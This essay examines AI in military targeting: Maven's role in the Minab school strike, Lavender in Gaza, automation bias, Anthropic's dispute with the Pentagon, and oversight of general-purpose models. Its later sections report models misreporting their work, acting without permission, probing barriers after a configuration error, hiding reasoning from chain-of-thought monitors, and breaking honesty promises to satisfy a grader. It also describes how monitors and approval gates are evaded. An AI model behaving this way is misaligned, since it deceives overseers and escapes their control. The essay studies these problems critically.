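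The system therefore gives reasons for its choice of weapon that a user can check. An officer who thinks the software has missed a closer aircraft can look at the map. CSIS does not describe the software explaining why it labelled an object as it did, how confident it was, or how old the intelligence behind a target is. In terms of the Army's three levels of transparency, the system gives reasons for its choice of weapon but seems to give little beyond the proposal itself for its choice of target.

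This may not matter much for a tank in a field, since the user can open the picture and look. A picture can also confirm that a building is there, but the claim that an enemy navy uses it comes from a record that somebody wrote, possibly years ago. To judge the record, the user has to know when somebody last checked it.

### The school in Minab

ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) counts 156 people killed in the strike on the school: 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football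 pitch.

The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is also strong. In September, a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that they did and that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May. Yet the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump has said it may never be possible to determine fault.

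The reasons for the mistake are less certain, because accounts of them come mostly from anonymous officials. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, and nobody updated the database. Before the war, staff entered the site in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

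Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, has said that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

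Both accounts could be correct, because software can work as designed while its users misunderstand its purpose. In that case, the staff would have failed the third test of comprehension, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and one sentence in a training course could have corrected the misunderstanding.

SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites CNN's reporting, in which sources said the targeting systems displayed warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes that relied on those records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this to save time, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If so, someone had the information needed to doubt the target and went ahead. It matters whether staff misunderstood the software or commanders overrode its warnings, because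 better training and displays would help only with misunderstanding.

The UN mission gave a third account, in which American forces did not properly verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site before acting on it. This is hard to reconcile with the building being on the list only because of an old record, though planners may have had both the record and the intelligence.

Over-reliance on AI also cannot be the whole explanation, because the record was wrong for years before it entered Maven, and human reviewers kept missing the error. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military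 tasks can speed up this kind of error. He adds that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added a feature that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some. Maven now does something like what the staff wrongly assumed it did in February. This is an improvement, but it also gives staff a better reason to stop checking. They need to know what share of stale records the feature misses, and nobody has published that figure.

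As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its own findings. In March Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The investigator submitted the report in April. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Fogarty's report on the *Vincennes* was public, in censored form, within two months of the shootdown.

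### A target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could take longer than that if several people worked at once. If each target took one person 20 minutes, the list would require about 333 hours of work, or 14 reviewers at any moment. Covering the full day in eight-hour shifts would take 42 people. According to Newsmax, the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, which at 20 minutes per target would require four to seven reviewers at any moment. The actual staffing is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long a typical review took.

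Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets beforehand, including Minab, so there was also more time than the 86 seconds suggest. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Much of the work saved was probably clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. A commander could have used the time saved to examine each target for longer, but the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets instead.

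Extra review time helps only if the reviewer looks at new evidence. Someone who spent 20 minutes rereading the Minab record would still have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, whereas a recent satellite image might have raised doubts in one minute.

Hegseth cut the Pentagon teams that looked for civilians near targets by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. According to the officials, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. At 20 minutes a target, the one person left would have needed 42 working days to review the first day's list.

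### Lavender

Israel had faced similar questions in Gaza. *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, described a system of that name. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that it gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said that changing phones often, or sharing a chat group with a known militant, could raise the score, and that early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

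According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then approved the system for wide use. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They did not have to find out why the machine had picked him or examine the raw intelligence.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 26 working days. If a tenth were wrong, the list would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking each person's sex would remove any women among them but none of the men. The error rate would also have depended on the score that someone chose as the threshold for counting a person as a militant. Lowering that threshold adds targets with weaker evidence against them.

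The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. On the reviews, the army may be describing its rules and the officers what happened in practice, since an analyst can be required to make an independent check and still spend 20 seconds on it. But their accounts of what the software did contradict each other, and outsiders cannot tell which is right because the officers spoke anonymously and the army has published no test results.

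### How people weigh a machine's advice

Reports from Minab and Gaza describe people who deferred to software, but they cannot show how common this is. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured such deference in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile before and after receiving advice, the same task that the West Point cadets did in 2025.

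People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little more and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's confidence in themselves and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also mattered.

This pattern is worrying for Maven, because the Pentagon has been adding users faster than they can gain long experience, and most are new. A short course may take them from wariness to trusting the software too much. The inference is loose, though, since knowing about AI in general is different from knowing Maven.

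The cadets judged the advice better than the public did, which suggests that military users may do better than the nine-country results imply. But cadets are not yet officers, and they had no list of 1,000 targets and no commander hurrying them. They could also look at the aircraft before and after hearing the advice, so they could check it against their own evidence. Central Command's staff had such evidence only if somebody obtained a recent picture of the school. A more useful experiment would give experienced targeting staff a long list with a few outdated records and count how many of those they catch with and without the software.

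### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Claude was helping staff work faster in Maven, its maker, Anthropic, was arguing with the Pentagon about how else it could be used. Anthropic had signed a contract in July 2025 that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the time CSIS described the case.

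Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that language models were not ready for this use and needed more testing. The company was also concerned about surveillance, because AI can combine scattered data, much of it public, into an intimate picture of anyone, and existing law may not prevent this.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought. They also worried that Claude was the only such model integrated into the relevant classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department would never again depend on a single model. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

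The Pentagon is right that a supplier's contract is an odd way to decide how a country fights. A commander under attack should not have to wonder whether a company will object. But Anthropic also had reason to doubt that Pentagon policy would adequately replace the terms of its contract. Manson says the talks seem to have depended partly on the word "appropriate", which the Pentagon uses as its standard for human judgement but has not defined. That vagueness matters more because the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring.

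The technical gap between the two positions is also narrowing. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations in May 2026, that parts of Palantir's platform can already connect sensor to weapon automatically once a person has approved the target. A contract like Anthropic's would then protect only that approval step.

Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because people approved that target. The limits would have ruled out a weapon that chose the school by itself, but would have allowed a staff officer to approve the school from a list without knowing that the record was years old.

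## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a general-purpose model that can translate, write software, summarise intelligence and work through long tasks by itself, whereas Patriot had one job. Hawley suspected that promoters of newer machines would dismiss his experience, thinking "that old stuff doesn't apply". Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons who wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars*, called the Army's lessons vital for understanding lethal systems. Both were writing in 2017, about weapons and self-driving cars. Some of the lessons hold better than others for a model like Claude.

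### A person at the console

The Patriot shootdowns showed that a person at the console may control very little. This applies at least as much to someone supervising an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks without further instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used only by its staff, that could work for very long periods. The usual safeguards blocked forbidden actions and asked the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence produced something the user would not have approved.

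An AI agent arranging a supply convoy could request permission to open the route plan, then to copy part of it into a table, then to send the table to a haulage firm. An officer might approve each request within seconds, and the convoy's route would then be outside the Army.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. When the company replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

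For models in training, the first monitor is now usually another model. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this monitor can order a halt through a central system called Control Room, which takes at most 35 seconds. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before returning an answer, so if Control Room breaks down, no model can return one. This is a much safer default than Patriot's automatic mode, which fired unless somebody stopped it. But it protects only against a failure of Control Room itself. If the monitor misses a problem, the model keeps running. Even when the monitor catches one, 300 agents working at once would do almost three hours of work between them in 35 seconds.

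### Expertise that goes out of date

Hawley argued that automation increases the expertise a crew needs. General-purpose models seem to reduce it, because anyone who can write a sentence can use one, but checking their work is harder. An intelligence officer who doesn't read Persian can quickly get a fluent translation of an intercepted message, but can't tell whether the model has turned a question into an order. As these models make unfamiliar work easier to take on, more of their users will be unable to spot the mistakes. This is an inference from Hawley's argument, whose evidence comes mostly from one weapon.

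Hawley wanted crews to build expertise on "tough cases", which assumes that the system stays the same for long enough for them to learn it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, shows how a new version can break that assumption. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue without asking permission. Someone used to the older model would have had good reason to trust the new one more, and that trust would have been misplaced.

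OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so this problem never reached the public. The model would have gone into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up too easily.

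Hawley calls the stage between manual control and reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground". The machine still needs a person at critical moments, but the person intervenes too seldom to stay good at it. General-purpose models are now at this stage, and frequent updates make it harder for their users to get better at intervening.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations from AI systems have a mixed record of helping people. The best result came from language models, whose written arguments helped people with logic questions. With advanced models, it is harder to know whether an explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

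In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistics of the time found activity in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Heat maps and several more sophisticated methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no reasoning to explain. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against alternatives. Before buying an explanation tool, an armed force could run a simple version of this test by using the tool on both a trained and an untrained network and asking operators to tell the two sets of explanations apart.

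Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. This method is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even an accurate chain of thought can therefore leave out much of how the model reached its answer.

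This is one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, has shifted its priority from fully explaining a network's mechanisms to work that could make models safer within about 18 months. That work includes monitors that read a model's internal activity, though Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

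Neither team has shown that full explanation is impossible, and Anthropic's team also changed its main goal because the company urgently needed to find out why its models had misbehaved. But no armed force is likely to match either team's access to the inside of very large models. If these teams have stopped making a full explanation their main goal, a missile crew should not count on getting one. Moreover, the new tools are for engineers, the group that gained most from DARPA's programme.

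### Limits on a model without one task

Auto GCAS works because the ground is easy to define. A general-purpose model has no such single boundary, but its developers can limit what it can reach. OpenAI no longer connects its frontier models to the live internet during training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the company's safety policy. Like a run-time monitor on an aircraft, this limit does not require anyone to understand the system it constrains.

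Mapped terrain rarely changes, but people have to configure the barrier around a model, and a persistent model may find any mistake they make. On 20 September 2026 a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. The monitor detected this, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The long-running model behaved similarly, often looking for a way round barriers where earlier models had given up.

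The limits also loosen as a model becomes useful. Once a model has left training, OpenAI's staff can give it access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code. The company then relies more on monitoring and alignment, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that alignment cannot yet be the only safeguard. A military headquarters would face the same pressure to loosen limits, because an assistant that can read only one folder is easy to contain but of little use to a planner. An assistant that helps plan strikes needs the target database, the maps and a way to send orders.

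### Warnings with consequences

The Army ignored repeated warnings about Patriot. The AI companies' record in 2026 is better, though it covers only a few months. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in an internal policy to pause development of any model whose cybersecurity risk reached "Critical". In August the company decided that Astra had reached that level and, for the first time, paused some of its work over safety. OpenAI said that many jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

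The Army's 2006 test of Patriot software also produced a clear warning, but no rule specified what had to happen when crews fell short. OpenAI's rule did specify this, which is probably why it had an effect. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote it and can change it. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the policy that August, and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

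The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, sees growing complacency about AI: "We have become numb to all this." He thinks people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of a planned use, although he gave OpenAI credit for pausing and publishing details. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing such systems.

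*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, presents the military as the model to follow. It argues that new weapons must pass safety reviews and independent tests, and that the Pentagon puts its own staff in contractors' factories, while AI developers police themselves. The criticism of developers is fair, but the comparison is generous to the Pentagon, whose tests of Patriot found faults that the system's crews never heard about.

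OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups access to its models and records, partly under political pressure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the law to go further and let regulators block a model's release or even its training. The Army's evaluator had no such power over the training of Patriot crews.

### Where the analogy breaks

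These lessons are mostly about people and institutions, which have not changed much since 2003. The machines have changed much more. Auditors could trace the failure at Dhahran to Patriot's clock, but the logic of a learned model cannot be retraced this way because nobody wrote it. Lindsey says that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can only estimate this, and even good estimates are unlikely to be as exact as the auditors' account of the clock.

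Tests of advanced AI are also harder to interpret. Given the same radar data, Patriot's computer did the same thing in a test as in a battle. A general-purpose model may notice signs that a task is artificial and adjust its behaviour to what it infers the testers want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Tests can therefore help a buyer choose between two models but give a poor estimate of how often either will fail. Running more tests does not improve the estimate, because the statistics assume that the trials resemble real use.

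The way developers train these models creates a more serious problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers want the model to learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

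*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the AI deception-testing group Apollo Research, used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot, one on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Telling the model this in its instructions would not have worked as well, because a capable model may suspect a test. Each copy then attempted coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

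| Promises broken | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Later snapshot | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column, where the leaders wanted the task finished. The later snapshot broke it less often there, and the difference was much larger than in the earlier snapshot. It already broke the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from documents in which the grader valued honesty.

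The public never used these snapshots, and safety training might have changed the result. But the experiment quantifies Boothby's worry that a system may reach right answers for the wrong reasons. Højmark and colleagues expect the habit to be hard to remove, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks. They also argue that the model's behaviour may become unreliable when no grader is present. If a contractor trained a targeting assistant with a grader that rewarded complete-looking files, the assistant might learn to fill gaps in the intelligence with guesses, and an evaluator that favoured the same kind of file would pass it.

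Finally, the supervisor may know less than the machine. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which companies could relax as safety methods improve. Such limits must be measurable, and these would be hard to measure precisely. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

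Bainbridge asked how an operator can check a computer that makes better decisions than he does, but her operators at least knew the plant. For models with more knowledge than their supervisors on most subjects, companies have so far used other models as monitors. This works as long as the monitor and the model fail in different ways. If they come from the same data and training methods, the monitor may miss the model's errors because it shares them, just as every Patriot battery had the same clock error.

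### Restrict, rely on the record, or race

One response is to restrict advanced models until people understand them better. The argument for this is that a wrong strike cannot be undone, while recent delays have been short. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November after shelving its predecessor in September. Patriot's automatic mode can defend against missile salvos without a language model, which answers the usual objection that a force without automation will lose people to them. Restrictions can also be selective, so that staff may use a model to translate or draft but not to nominate targets.

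A ban that lasts until AI systems can be fully explained could continue indefinitely, because the leading interpretability teams no longer put full explanation first. OpenAI's proposal has a more practical condition, that a company would have to show that people can still monitor a model before it passes the first limit.

Others would rely on a track record combined with limits on use, as doctors do with medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses and doses and keep collecting reports of harm, and this has worked well without complete understanding. The closest equivalent for AI is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to write such documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement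 learning. It treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

The comparison with medicines is somewhat too favourable to AI. An AI model may be updated after testing and may behave differently while being tested, whereas later tablets contain the same chemical as the ones in the trial and a tablet does not respond to being in a trial. An armed force could make a model more like a medicine by freezing it, giving it one task, and testing it again from the start after every update, but it would then lose much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive.

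The remaining position, close to Hegseth's, is to accept the risk because rivals will not wait. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are a few months apart and that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those estimates, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. Soldiers also die because their side has worse tools, and accident inquiries do not count those deaths.

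This is a good argument for quickly adopting a system that works, but a weaker one for adopting an unreliable system. Because of the 2003 shootdowns, the coalition effectively lost Patriot's missile defence for the rest of the invasion. Rivals may also be willing to slow down together. Axios reports that the leading AI companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work, and OpenAI argues that common standards would stop the more careful companies from falling behind. Its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments would play.
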